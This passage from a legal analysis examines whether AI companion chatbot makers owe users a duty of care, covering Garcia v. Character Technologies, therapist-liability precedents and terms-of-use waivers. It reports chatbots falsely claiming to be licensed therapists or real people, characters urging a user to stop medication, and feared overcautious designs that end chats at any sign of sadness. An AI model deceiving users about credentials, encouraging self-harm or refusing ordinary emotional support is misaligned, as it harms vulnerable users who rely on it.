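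- **Claims against Google**, both as the maker of a component of Character.AI and for knowingly assisting Character Technologies. These depended on allegations about Google's technology, its cloud services and its internal research.

The judge dismissed one claim outright, intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida courts require outrageous conduct, which typically involves offensive physical contact, and all of Sewell's interactions took place through a device. Even if the conduct had been outrageous, the defendants had directed it at Sewell and not at his mother, who was not present to witness it. A court can find a chatbot company's conduct not outrageous enough for this claim and still hold, on a negligence claim, that the company owed its users a duty of care.

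Conway was also "not prepared" to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment. Her ruling started a debate, and if courts decide that such output is protected, claims like Garcia's could fail even where a company owes a duty.

### The therapist character and the missing disclaimers

One of the characters Sewell talked to was presented as a "licensed CBT therapist". CBT, or cognitive behavioural therapy, is a common talking therapy. In her claim under Florida's law on deceptive trade practices, Garcia alleged that Character.AI promoted characters that insisted they were real people, and others that posed as psychologists or therapists with expertise in particular treatments.

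The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let this claim continue, but Judge Conway noted that Garcia had never specifically alleged that her son believed the mental health characters were licensed. Garcia had alleged that he believed the characters were real, and Conway accepted that the app's human-like design had harmed him in that way. Garcia may have since added the missing allegation, because her written testimony to the US Senate in September 2025 (Garcia, 2025) cites a second amended complaint, which replaced the version Conway had ruled on.

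In ruling on duty, Conway relied on the release of a risky product and the defendants' knowledge of the risk, not on the therapist character. The same reasoning would apply to an app with no therapist characters. A user in Florida who relies on *Garcia* therefore does not need to prove that an AI companion acted as a therapist for a court to find a duty. Such proof could still matter to how much care the company owed and whether a special relationship existed.

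Conway did not mention the app's disclaimers in her order, partly because a company normally cannot yet rely on evidence of what appeared on the screen at that early stage. *Garcia* therefore did not hold that disclaimers are worthless, but the risk-based duty Conway found did not depend on their absence. The defence argument she recorded against a duty was that there was no special relationship, and she found a duty without one.

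### How California approaches duty

Many of the claims against OpenAI will depend on California law. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge brought together a group of them in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The group includes suits first filed in Los Angeles and San Francisco.

In California, section 1714 of the Civil Code makes everyone responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. A defendant whose own conduct injured the plaintiff therefore owed the plaintiff a duty of care, unless the defendant persuades the court to make an exception. The California Supreme Court set out the considerations for making an exception in *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), in which a guest injured his hand on a broken tap handle that his host knew about but had not warned him of.

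Some of the *Rowland* factors concern the link between the conduct and the injury: how foreseeable the harm was, how certain it is that the plaintiff suffered it, and how closely the conduct is connected to it. The others concern policy: the moral blame attached to the conduct, whether a duty would prevent future harm, how the duty would burden the defendant and affect the community, and whether insurance is available at a reasonable price.

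For AI companions, the surveys and OpenAI's own estimates make foreseeability fairly easy to show, but a close connection between the developer's conduct and the harm is harder to show. On policy, a plaintiff could point to the safeguards that companies have since adopted. A company could reply that a broad duty would lead it to cut off all emotional conversations, even those that help people.

In *Modisette v. Apple* (2018), a California appeal court held that Apple owed no duty of care to a family whose car was hit by a driver using its video-calling app, FaceTime. The family argued that Apple should have designed the app to lock while someone was driving. The court considered the connection between the design and the crash too remote, and it gave weight to the burden that a duty would impose. A chatbot plaintiff can distinguish the case because an AI companion generates the replies at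 issue, whereas FaceTime only transmitted the conversation that distracted the driver.

California courts have more freedom than Florida courts to decide that a defendant owes no duty of care. Kogan wrote that a Florida court cannot find that a defendant owes no duty if the defendant more likely than not created a foreseeable zone of risk. A California court can accept that the harm was foreseeable and still decide, for policy reasons, that a whole category of defendants owes no duty.

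Even so, a single company's disclaimer is unlikely to produce such an exception. The California Supreme Court explained in *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery* (2011) that judges should apply the factors to a general category of conduct, not to the details of one dispute. The category here might be releasing a conversational product that people in distress foreseeably use. California, like Florida, leaves it to the jury to decide details such as whether a particular user saw a particular notice in the first week.

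### How *Garcia* ended

Conway's ruling never reached an appeal court. FIRE, a free-speech group that supported an appeal, explains in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that a defendant in federal court cannot automatically appeal at once when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. The judge can permit an immediate appeal if resolving a decisive and debatable point of law might end the case much sooner. Character Technologies and Google asked for permission, and Conway refused in July 2025. She reasoned in part that the case would go forward even if the appeal succeeded, according to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025).

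Garcia then agreed to settle with Character.AI, both founders and Google, according to a court filing of 7 January 2026 (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health*, CNN). The defendants also agreed to settle four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The court documents did not disclose the terms, and judges still had to approve the agreements (Associated Press, 2026).

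The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or show good cause to reopen the case, according to JURIST. Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* still described the settlement as pending on 24 February, when an Orlando law firm was claiming a share of the money. No jury heard the evidence, and the settlement did not establish whether the chatbot caused Sewell's death.

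The order therefore binds no other judge, even in the same district. Conway was applying Florida law as a federal judge, and Florida's own courts have final authority over what that law means. Those courts must follow *McCain* because the state's highest court decided it. They have not decided whether the *McCain* rule covers a chatbot, or whether it prevails over the older rule on suicide. Goldman had expected the parties to argue duty again at summary judgment, with evidence, but they settled first.

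In another Florida case, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the man who carried out the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI is asking the court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The *McCain* rule covers risks to "others", not only to customers, but harm a user does to someone else is further removed from the chatbot's design than harm to the user.

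Plaintiffs who establish a duty of care may still collect little if the company cannot pay. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and is trying to sell or license substantially all its assets, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Families had already sued the company, as CBS News reported in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). A bankruptcy filing generally halts lawsuits against the company, and people with unpaid claims may have to share whatever the sale raises.

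Some campaigners want legislators to decide whether developers owe a duty. In *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), Allie Maloney, an analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children or guard against it. She calls on Congress to impose a duty to prevent reasonably foreseeable harm to minors, backed by safety evaluations with published results. Such a duty would help the 16-year-old in the variant of the sample case, but the adult would still have to establish a duty under state law.

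## Does acting as a therapist bring a therapist's duties?

The risk-based duty that Judge Conway found in *Garcia* requires a chatbot company to take reasonable care in releasing its product. An injured user may want a court to impose the stricter duties of a therapist, who must use the skill of a competent professional and may have to act when a patient is in danger, for example by arranging emergency care. Whether a company that denies being a therapist owes its users similar duties depends on how much weight courts give to that denial and to what the product does.

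When a licensed doctor has denied treating someone, several courts have not accepted the denial as decisive. They have been more cautious about imposing a therapist's duties on people who counsel others without claiming to be professionals. An AI companion resembles both groups in some ways, and no appellate court had ruled on one by early December 2026.

### When offering help creates a duty

Nobody has to help a stranger, but a person who starts to help can take on a duty to do it carefully. Lawyers call this an *assumed duty*. The usual statement of the rule is section 323 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American common law by the American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, professors and practising lawyers. The Restatement is not a statute, but courts often adopt parts of it. Under the version in a Kansas decision, *Cunningham v. Braum's Ice Cream*, the user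 of a companion app would have to show that:

- the company undertook to provide a service, whether or not anyone paid for it;
- the company should have recognised that the user needed the service for their protection;
- the company did not take reasonable care in providing it, and the user suffered physical harm as a result; and
- either the carelessness increased the risk of harm, or the harm happened because the user relied on the service.

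A free account therefore does not exempt a company from this rule. The company has a better argument about the need for protection. In the sample case, it could say that it offered conversation and exercises for low mood, not protection from suicide. That argument would be harder to make for an app with a feature that detects and responds to crises, since the only purpose of such a feature is protection.

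Reliance matters because a person who trusts one source of help may not look for another. Without the app, the user in the sample case might have phoned a friend. The sign-up notice weakens a claim based on reliance, since it told the user not to treat the app as a therapist. It does little to weaken a claim that careless replies increased the risk, because someone can know that an app is not a therapist and still be in more danger after using it.

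A promise alone may not create a duty of care. In *Bell v. Hutsell* (2011), parents had told their son they would not allow alcohol at his party, but guests allegedly drank there anyway. The Illinois Supreme Court found no voluntary undertaking because the parents had done nothing to carry out their stated intention. By the same reasoning, a slogan such as "always here to listen" or an announcement of future safeguards probably creates no duty by itself. But a company whose app has talked to a user about depression every night for six weeks has done more than state an intention.

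### How much skill the user can expect

Under the standard of care in Section 299A of the same Restatement, someone who provides services in a profession or trade must use the skill and knowledge that its members in good standing normally have, unless they represent that they have more or less. The New Jersey Courts cite the section in a model jury instruction that also refers to cases on architects, so the rule applies outside medicine too.

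The exception for people who claim less skill is probably the best legal support for a notice that an app is not a therapist. A company can argue that courts should not hold it to a therapist's standard because it told users plainly that they would not get a therapist's skill.

Claiming greater skill can raise the standard of care. In *Duffey Law Office, S.C. v. Tank Transport, Inc* (1995), the Court of Appeals of Wisconsin considered whether a lawyer who claims more expertise than the average lawyer in the state must meet a correspondingly higher standard. A Wisconsin jury instruction approved in September 2025 follows *Duffey* in holding lawyers to their "claimed expertise". According to the notes in the Wisconsin Court System's *Wis JI-Civil 1023.5C* (2025), the higher standard applies whether or not the lawyer uses the restricted title "specialist". A chatbot company could similarly raise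 its standard of care by advertising clinical expertise, even if it never uses the word "therapist".

Some companies, such as the maker of the Ash app, send both messages. A court would have to decide what a reasonable user would understand from the whole presentation, and a prominent advertisement could easily outweigh a notice that users see once.

A court could also apply an intermediate standard and compare the company with competent makers of emotional support apps. In *Spead v. Tomlinson* (1904), the New Hampshire Supreme Court considered, among other questions, whether a Christian Science healer had treated a patient with the care and skill of "the ordinary Christian Scientist", a comparison with other such healers rather than with physicians. But emotional support apps are new, and their makers have few settled practices to serve as a standard.

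### When a doctor denies having a patient

Courts usually infer a treatment relationship from what the doctor did and what the patient reasonably expected, even without a written contract. Doctors have tried to prevent that inference with notices much like those in companion apps, especially when an employer or insurer pays for the examination.

*White v. Harris* (Vermont Supreme Court, 2011) is one of the closest mental health cases. A 14-year-old girl with ongoing psychiatric problems had a single 90-minute video consultation with a psychiatrist as part of a research study. She and her mother signed a consent form. In his written evaluation, the psychiatrist gave a diagnosis and recommended treatment, but said he would not provide follow-up services or prescribe anything himself. The girl died by suicide about ten months later, and her parents sued the psychiatrist's employer.

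The trial judge dismissed the claim against the employer, finding the contact "so minimal as to not establish a physician-patient relationship". The Vermont Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that the psychiatrist had evaluated the girl and that everyone involved expected his expertise to help in her treatment. The consultation therefore created a limited relationship and a duty to carry it out with professional care. The limits he had set in writing helped define the scope of that duty but did not eliminate it. He also remained responsible after the consultation ended for mistakes he had made during it.

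The court also warned against confusing the existence of a duty with the standard of care. It held only that the psychiatrist owed a duty, and left expert witnesses to explain what a careful psychiatrist would have done. If a court took the same approach to a chatbot, a "not a therapist" disclaimer would be relevant mainly to the standard of care, when experts describe what the company should have done.

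Jeremy Ritchie, an Arizona patient, signed a more explicit notice before a medical examination. He had hurt his back in 2000, and his workers' compensation insurer hired Dr Scott Krasner to examine him. The notice read "no Doctor/Patient relationship exists between you and Dr. Krasner", according to the law firm Osborn Maledon's *Ritchie v. Krasner*. Krasner concluded that the injury was not serious, but Ritchie had a compressed spinal cord that went undiagnosed for months. He died in 2004, and a jury awarded his family $5 million, finding Krasner 28.5% at fault.

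Krasner appealed, arguing that he owed no duty without a doctor-patient relationship. In *Ritchie v. Krasner* (2009), the Court of Appeals of Arizona held that a doctor who performs such an examination owes a duty of reasonable care even without a formal relationship. The court confined the rule Krasner relied on to cases where the doctor has "no intent to treat, care for or otherwise benefit the employee", American Medical News (2009) reported. Arizona law already favoured this result, because the state's highest court had abandoned the requirement of a formal relationship in *Stanley v. McCarver*, according to the State Bar of Arizona's *Medical Duty of Care*.

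Utah's courts reached the opposite result in 2021. An injured worker named Kirk sued a Dr Anderson, claiming that a mistaken examination had delayed his compensation case and that the delay had injured him, according to WorkCompWriter (2021). The court held that Anderson did not owe Kirk a treating doctor's duty. It stressed that Anderson had told Kirk during the examination that they were not forming a doctor-patient relationship, according to a case summary in LexisNexis' *Utah* (2021).

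The Utah notice accurately described the examination. Anderson was producing an opinion for someone else, and Kirk had no reason to expect treatment from him. LSU's *Occupational Physician–Patient Relationship* draws the same distinction. A doctor who screens a worker for an employer has no treatment relationship with the worker, but a doctor who treats the worker does, to the extent of that treatment. An AI companion has no such outside client. It talks to the user for the user's benefit, or at least the company markets it that way, so a denial that it is helping the user is less believable than Anderson's was.

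Even so, a chatbot company has a good reply to all these cases. The defendants were doctors, or organisations responsible for doctors, and nobody disputed that they had professional training. The courts were deciding whether a professional could stop acting as one by signing a form, not whether an unlicensed person or company becomes a professional by talking about the same problems.

### The pastors in California

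In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the Supreme Court of California considered a claim against counsellors without a licence. Kenneth Nally, a 24-year-old member of a Protestant church, had talked to several of its pastors about his depression. After he attempted suicide in March 1979, he told two of them in hospital that he was sorry he had not succeeded, and they did not pass this on. He died by suicide about three weeks later, and his parents sued the church and four pastors.

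An appeal court held that "nontherapist counselors", whether religious or secular, must refer suicidal people to qualified professionals. The Supreme Court rejected that duty. It defined a nontherapist counselor as someone other than a licensed psychotherapist who counsels people about emotional and spiritual problems. AI companions fit that description in many of their conversations.

Chief Justice Lucas, writing for five of the seven justices, wrote that California had imposed a duty to prevent suicide only in special relationships, such as that between a hospital and a patient in its care. Knowing that someone might die by suicide was not enough. The link between the pastors' conduct and the death was also weak. Five physicians and a psychiatrist had examined Nally in his last weeks, the pastors had arranged or encouraged many of those visits, and his parents had rejected advice to place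 him in a psychiatric hospital.

Lucas also gave policy reasons. A duty to refer might stifle free and religious counselling, and might frighten people away from help if they thought confiding in someone could lead to involuntary commitment. The plaintiffs' experts had described vague standards that varied between counsellors. Judges would also have trouble setting standards for pastors of different faiths without interfering in religion. California's legislature had exempted clergy from licensing as counsellors and tried to encourage voluntary help, so Lucas was reluctant to extend liability to "voluntary, noncommercial and noncustodial relationships".

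But in a footnote, the majority left open the possibility of liability for nontherapist counsellors "who hold themselves out as professionals". In the variant of the sample case where the chatbot claims to be a licensed therapist, the user would rely on that footnote. The company would answer that its notice shows it never held itself out as a professional, and that it did not approve the chatbot's false statement. That answer would be weaker if the company kept offering its chatbots while knowing that they often made such claims.

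Justice Kaufman, joined by Justice Broussard, thought the pastors did owe a duty. He agreed that the parents should lose only because the pastors had met it. He disagreed with the majority partly about whether to judge the church by its description of itself. The majority quoted the senior pastor's testimony that the church did not run a counselling centre and received no payment for counselling. Kaufman looked at what the counsellors did and what they claimed they could do. A secretary booked their appointments, and about half the people who sought counselling came from outside the church. One pastor testified that he could handle "any type of emotional problem", and his guide for counsellors covered deep depression, suicide and schizophrenia.

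Based on this evidence, Kaufman would have held that a counsellor who takes on someone they see is suicidal has a modest duty to recognise the limits of their own competence and advise the person to seek medical care. He did not want to make pastors into psychiatrists, and he excluded telephone hotlines and well-meaning friends from this duty. Griffith and Young, two psychiatrists who reviewed the case, expected psychiatric experts to take part in more suits against pastoral counsellors, but the majority's decision left little room for such suits in California.

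### The school counsellors in Maryland

Three years later, in *Eisel v. Board of Education* (1991), the Supreme Court of Maryland recognised a duty for school counsellors. Classmates of 13-year-old Nicole Eisel had allegedly told a school counsellor that Nicole intended to kill herself. Two counsellors questioned her, and she denied it. They did not tell her parents. Nicole died soon afterwards, away from school, in an apparent murder-suicide pact with another girl.

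The court held that school counsellors must use reasonable means to try to prevent a suicide when they are on notice that a child or adolescent student intends one. It acknowledged *Nally* but distinguished the cases that had found no duty. Nicole was an adolescent, and her father argued that the counsellors should have called him so that he could protect her, not that they should have restrained her.

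Judge Rodowsky, who wrote the opinion, found the counsellors' relationship with pupils "not devoid of therapeutic overtones". The counsellors' job description included identifying and helping pupils with significant problems, and one counsellor had taken training on suicide. Schools also have a special duty to protect pupils because they partly stand in for parents.

The burden on the counsellors was light, since a telephone call would have been enough. The school's policy already exempted suicide from confidentiality. A 1986 Maryland law on youth suicide prevention in schools did not let families sue, but Rodowsky treated it as evidence that the public expected schools to act. He also refused to treat every adolescent suicide as a voluntary act that frees everyone else from responsibility. The American School Counselor Association's *Suicide* credits the case as the first to establish that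 school counsellors owe this duty.

### How a companion app compares

The table compares the pastors, the school counsellors and the Vermont psychiatrist with the company in the sample case.

| | Pastors | School counsellors | Video psychiatrist | Companion app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Payment** | None for counselling | School salary | Research study | Commercial product, even if an account is free |
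| **Claimed skill** | Disputed: spiritual guidance or help with serious illness | Help for troubled pupils | Professional expertise | "Always here to listen", exercises for low mood, "not a therapist" |
| **Knowledge of the person's state** | Knew of a suicide attempt | Told of suicidal statements | Had a recent medical evaluation | Holds the chats, but staff may never read them |
| **Ability to intervene** | Could advise and refer | Could call a parent | Could advise the treatment team | Can change replies, offer a crisis line or end a chat |
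| **Scale** | Congregation of over 10,000 | One school | One patient | Potentially millions of users |
| **Court's decision** | No duty | Duty | Duty | None yet |

*Nally* is a weaker precedent for a chatbot company than it first appears, because the company markets its product and charges for it. Much of the majority's concern was that volunteers and religious advisers might stop helping if they could be sued. A company with subscription revenue can usually buy insurance, add the cost to its price and pay clinicians to review its product. Courts would also avoid the constitutional problem of setting standards for religious counselling, although companies raise free-speech objections of their own.

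The comparison is less clear when it comes to knowledge, because a chatbot can receive an explicit statement of suicidal intent without anyone at the company learning of it. The company might argue that it was not "on notice" in the way the school counsellors were. That argument is weak if the company's software flagged the conversation. It seems unattractive even if the software did not, because the company decided what the software should detect. Detection is still imperfect, however, as OpenAI warned when it published its estimates of users in crisis.

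A telephone call from the school counsellors would probably have reached someone able to protect Nicole. An app may not know the user's real name or location, let alone how to contact a parent. But it can change its own replies immediately, at little cost per conversation. A court could therefore reasonably require an app to stop encouraging self-harm and to direct the user to a crisis line, without requiring the company to contact the family of every user it considers at risk.

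That distinction matters more when a product has many users. At ChatGPT's size, a duty to have staff assess every possible crisis could mean reviewing over a million conversations a week, many of them false alarms. A flaw in the replies is also more serious at that size, because the company may repeat the same mistake with thousands of users.

The 16-year-old in the variant of the sample case has the best claim to a duty like the one in *Eisel*. Recent statutes on companion chatbots could also help show what the public expects, as Maryland's law on schools did. But the company has not taken over a parent's role as a school does, and the counsellors in *Eisel* were professionals who dealt with a pupil face to face. The adult would have to rely more on the company's advertising and on what happened in the chats.

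The most important difference may be that lawsuits over chatbots often allege that the replies themselves made things worse. In *Nally*, the Supreme Court was deciding whether counsellors had to refer people elsewhere, as the appeal court's rule would have required. Nally's parents had also alleged that the pastors discouraged him from seeking professional care, but the evidence showed that they had encouraged it. If a chatbot persuaded a user to stop taking medication, as two Character.AI characters tried to do in the consumer groups' test, the user could argue that this was ordinary careless conduct and that *Nally* did not excuse it.

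### The duty to protect other people

Therapists can also owe a duty to people they have never met. In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar was an outpatient at a University of California hospital in Berkeley. According to the complaint in the resulting lawsuit, he told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police detained Poddar at the psychologist's request but released him because he seemed rational, and the psychologist's superior ordered no further action. Nobody warned Tatiana or her parents, and Poddar killed her.

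In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California held that the parents of Tatiana Tarasoff, who was killed by a psychotherapy patient, could sue his therapists. If a therapist concludes, or by professional standards should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person. Depending on the facts, this may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps. The defendants argued, with support from professional associations, that therapists cannot reliably predict violence. They also argued that patients would be reluctant to confide in a therapist who might warn others. Justice Tobriner answered that the law required only ordinary professional skill, and that the risk of some unnecessary warnings was acceptable given the lives that might be saved.

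The duty came from the relationship between therapist and patient. The court dismissed the claim against the police officers, who had held Poddar and knew of the concern, because the parents had not shown a relationship between Poddar and the officers that would create a duty to Tatiana. A chatbot company would argue that it is more like the police because it learned of a danger without treating anyone. The label "not a therapist" may therefore help the company more in a lawsuit by a victim's family than in one by the user. OpenAI is already arguing in the Florida State University case that it had no duty to warn.

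The family might also have a claim if the company had chosen to monitor chats for threats. Under section 324A of the Restatement, which California follows, someone who undertakes a service that they should recognise as necessary to protect third persons can be liable for doing it carelessly. Advocate Magazine's *Absent a special relationship between plaintiff and defendant* explains that the plaintiff must also meet another condition, such as showing that the carelessness increased the risk. A company that monitors chats for violence could therefore face a claim that a company with no monitoring would avoid, which unfortunately gives companies a reason not to monitor.

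The family of a user who harms only themselves can rely less on *Tarasoff*. The majority in *Nally* explained that a California appeal court had declined to extend the duty to warn to cases where a patient threatens suicide, partly to protect confidentiality in treatment. A psychiatrist may still be liable for treating such a patient carelessly.

### The company's duty and the chatbot's role

In all these cases, the courts examined decisions made by people. A chatbot is not a legal person, so it cannot owe a legal duty or be sued. When an employed therapist is careless, a court can usually hold the clinic responsible. A chatbot is not an employee, so a plaintiff suing its developer has to identify something the company itself did carelessly.

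That could be a failure to test how the chatbot responds in long conversations, a decision to reward replies that keep depressed users talking, or a failure to stop characters from claiming to hold licences. A single bad reply can be evidence of such a failure but does not prove one, because even a careful company's chatbot will produce some bad replies.

A jury applying a "therapist's standard" would do better to ask about the company's conduct than about whether a competent therapist would have written the chatbot's reply, because the second question treats the chatbot as the professional. If the company offers help with depression, the jury could ask whether it designed, tested and monitored the product using the clinical knowledge that a competent provider of such help would have used. The experts might include psychiatrists and software safety engineers.

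Legal status as a therapist would also give a company some protections. California caps damages for pain and suffering in malpractice cases against licensed health care providers, and since *Tarasoff* it has limited psychotherapists' liability for violence by their patients. A company that insists it is not a health care provider probably cannot claim these protections if it faces an ordinary negligence or product liability claim.

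### What clinicians and scholars want

The editorial *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* measures chatbots against the duties of a clinician. Writing as a psychiatrist, its author argues that a licensed professional who gave some of the same advice would probably face a malpractice suit. The author also warns that companies can avoid regulation by calling their products coaching, life advice or support, and proposes requiring companies to show that a product is safe before releasing it widely, so that users do not have to discover the dangers themselves.

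The comparison shows how far some replies fall below clinical practice but does not establish that every company should have to meet a clinical standard. Plenty of advice from friends would be malpractice if a psychiatrist gave it. A therapist also assesses the patient, obtains informed consent and keeps what the patient says confidential within known limits. A general assistant that a user turns to one night for comfort does none of this, so if the full standard applied, its maker would be in breach from the first message. The case for a clinical standard is much stronger when a company sells its app as treatment.

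Others would require only reasonable care in design. Sayidali's reading of *Garcia* fits this view, because under it developers must anticipate the kinds of harm a human-like product might cause. Kaufman's modest duty to recognise limits and recommend medical care could be part of that care. Teo and colleagues point out that some users become vulnerable through their relationship with the chatbot, so a company cannot identify every vulnerable user in advance. Reasonable care might then include checking how conversations develop over weeks, as well as testing the product before release.

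The *Nally* majority's warning about counselling is the best legal statement of the concern that any duty will make chatbots refuse to listen. Teo and colleagues, who do not oppose regulation, describe a related conflict between protecting users and respecting their choices. They point out that a companion needs some human warmth to be useful, and that people report real benefits from it. A company worried about lawsuits could program its chatbot to answer every mention of sadness with a telephone number and then end the chat.

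Kaufman thought the majority exaggerated this danger, since the duty he described would usually require only advice to see a doctor. His answer may be less reassuring for a chatbot company than for a church, because a pastor can judge how to give that advice to one person, while a company sets its policy for millions of users and may choose whichever response its lawyers consider safest. A court could reduce the incentive to do so by stating that reasonable care allows a chatbot to keep talking while it encourages the user to get help, and that an abrupt refusal can itself be careless.

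## Can the terms of use waive liability for the harm?

A waiver is a contractual defence, so it can succeed even if the app acted as a therapist and the company breached a duty of care. American courts enforce many waivers for risky recreation, such as parachuting, but rarely enforce them for medical care. A companion app falls somewhere between the two.

### What the terms contain

The table compares Character.AI's terms with OpenAI's US and European terms for ChatGPT.

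| | ChatGPT, US | Character.AI | ChatGPT, Europe (consumers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Most a user can recover** | $100 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater | $100 or the amount paid, whichever is greater | No fixed cap |
| **Promise about quality** | None ("as is") | None ("as is") | Reasonable skill and care |
| **Relying on replies** | Not as a substitute for professional advice | Treat everything as fiction | Not as a substitute for professional advice |
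| **Where disputes go** | Arbitration, with a 30-day opt-out | Arbitration, with a 30-day opt-out | Local courts |

The European column comes from OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*. Most of the Character.AI column comes from Terms.Law's *Score Breakdown by Category* (2026), an automated review of terms that Character.AI last updated in August 2025. According to the review, Character.AI also gives users only one year to bring a claim. Smaller companies use similar clauses. Endearing AI's *Endearing Terms of Service* for its companion app begins with a notice to users that it limits liability, requires arbitration and rules out class actions.

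Under Character.AI's terms, users also release the company from claims for "injury (including death)", according to a copy on ConductAtlas, a website that archives companies' terms. The same clause makes users *indemnify* the company, meaning cover its losses. Read literally, it could require a dead user's estate to pay the company's legal costs in a lawsuit by the user's parents, though a court would be unlikely to enforce it that way.

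An "as is" clause removes warranties, the promises about quality that the law reads into a sale, but it does not remove a negligence claim. A company can cite a rule against relying on replies to argue that the user was partly to blame, but the rule is not a waiver. Only the cap and the release directly limit what an injured user can recover in negligence.

A liability cap's wording can also weaken it. OpenAI limits its total liability "under these Terms" and does not mention negligence or injury. California law governs the US terms, and courts there expect a release to make clear that the signer is giving up negligence claims, so a user could argue that OpenAI's cap covers only contract disputes. Florida is more lenient. Its Supreme Court held in *Sanislo v. Give Kids the World* (2015) that a release can cover negligence without using the word. OpenAI has cited its terms in defending against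 the Raine family's lawsuit, which a later section covers.

### Whether the user agreed

Courts generally enforce online terms, even ones the user hasn't read, if the company displayed them conspicuously and the user clearly showed agreement.

The mother who told the Senate about Character.AI's $100 cap had sued in Texas under the initials A.F. Her testimony, *Testimony of A.F* (2025), includes the company's motion to send her case to arbitration. According to the motion, her son created his account in July 2023, when new users had to tick a box below a blue link to the terms. The other child in the case signed up in August 2024, when the app told users that they accepted the terms by pressing a button.

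Courts usually enforce terms that a user accepted by ticking a box. Haynes Boone's *Arbitration in the Fifth* (2026), a law firm's digest of federal rulings, reports a March 2026 example from Louisiana. Terms presented only in a notice beside a button are easier to challenge. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), a federal appeals court refused to enforce terms that a website had mentioned in tiny grey type. The adult in the sample case clicked to accept the terms and would probably lose on this point.

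### When the user is a child

A child can usually make a contract but can also *disaffirm*, or cancel, it before turning 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards. If the child dies within that period, California's Family Code gives this right to the child's heirs or personal representative. In her complaint, Megan Garcia disaffirmed any agreement her son might have made with Character.AI. She also alleged that any such agreement was unconscionable, or too unfair to enforce. Judge Conway's ruling did not depend on the contract, and the case settled.

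Disaffirming a contract can remove the cap, the release and the arbitration clause together. In *Berg v. Traylor* (2007), a California appeals court let a child actor disaffirm both his contract with a talent manager and an arbitration award the manager had won against him. His mother, who had also signed the contract, still owed the money.

One of Character Technologies' two answers to this argument in A.F.'s case was that an arbitrator should decide whether the children could disaffirm, because its terms left every question about the arbitration clause to the arbitrator. Several courts have accepted that argument. In *STG v. Epic Games, Inc.* (2024), for example, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California ordered arbitration of claims that the video game Fortnite had harmed children. ChatGPT's US terms instead leave disputes about enforceability to the courts in San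 Francisco.

The company also argued that the children could not disaffirm (cancel) the contract while they kept using the app. Someone had opened one child's account after the lawsuit began, and the parents had alleged that both children would return to the app whenever they could. The parents saw this as a sign of addiction, but the company argued that addiction would make no difference. The company had some support from *C.M.D. v. Facebook* (2015), in which a federal appeals court held that children who kept using Facebook after suing had shown that they did not intend to disaffirm its terms. This argument would not help a company if the child had died or stopped using the app.

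Courts in Texas have reached different results on whether arbitration agreements bind children. Haynes Boone's *Arbitration in the Fifth* (2025) describes a ruling that a child had validly disaffirmed an arbitration agreement and that the agreement then could not bind people who had never signed it. But Volker's *Arbitration in the Fifth* (2026) reports a July 2026 decision, *Zhao v. United States Fencing Association*, that parents could bind their children to arbitration.

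A parent's signature can also bind a child to one clause of a contract but not another. Florida's Supreme Court let a parent agree to arbitration for a child in *Global Travel Marketing v. Shea* (2005), but refused to enforce a parent's release of a child's injury claim against a commercial motorsports park in *Kirton v. Fields* (2008). Florida's legislature later allowed parents to release some claims over the inherent risks of an activity. OpenAI's US terms require users under 18 to have a parent's permission, but a parent who gives permission has not necessarily accepted the contract, and a child may use the service without asking.

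### Families who never agreed

After a user dies, relatives may bring two kinds of claim. In a *survival claim*, the estate sues for harm the user suffered before dying, and the user's contract generally binds the estate. In a *wrongful death claim*, relatives sue for their own losses, such as the loss of a child's companionship or a parent's income. They can argue that they never agreed to the terms of use.

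In California, a user's agreement to the terms may limit claims by relatives who never signed them. In *Madison v. Superior Court* (1988), a case about the death of a student on a scuba course, an appeal court said that a person cannot sign away relatives' wrongful death claims. But if the person validly agreed to accept the risk of the company's negligence, the company can use that agreement as a defence against those claims. Garcia's right to disaffirm her son's contract therefore mattered even though she had never signed it.

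Arbitration clauses follow different rules. In *Ruiz v. Podolsky* (2010), California's Supreme Court relied on a statute covering malpractice claims against health care providers to hold that a patient's arbitration agreement with a doctor could bind the patient's family in a wrongful death case. In *Daniels v. Sunrise Senior Living* (2013), a California appeal court refused to extend this to a residential care home. A company that insists its chatbot provides no health care would therefore struggle to rely on *Ruiz*. The Texas Supreme Court, by contrast, held in *In re Labatt Food Service* (2009) that a worker's arbitration agreement bound his family, because their claim depended on the one he could have brought.

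### When a waiver is against public policy

A contract may be unenforceable even if an adult clearly accepted it. Section 1668 of California's Civil Code bars contracts that exempt someone from responsibility for fraud, wilful injury or a violation of law. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the state's Supreme Court confirmed that this rule also applies to contracts that cap damages for wilful injury instead of excluding them. A $100 cap would therefore not protect a chatbot company that deliberately harmed someone.

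Most chatbot plaintiffs allege negligence, and section 1668 does not automatically invalidate a waiver of liability for ordinary negligence. The leading case on such waivers is *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963). On entering a university hospital, Tunkl signed a form releasing it from liability for its staff's negligence if it had chosen them carefully. He was in great pain and under sedation, and probably could not read the form. California's Supreme Court held the release invalid because the contract affected the public interest.

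Justice Tobriner, who later wrote the *Tarasoff* decision, identified six features of such contracts and explained that a contract need not have all of them. Three are fairly clear in the sample case:

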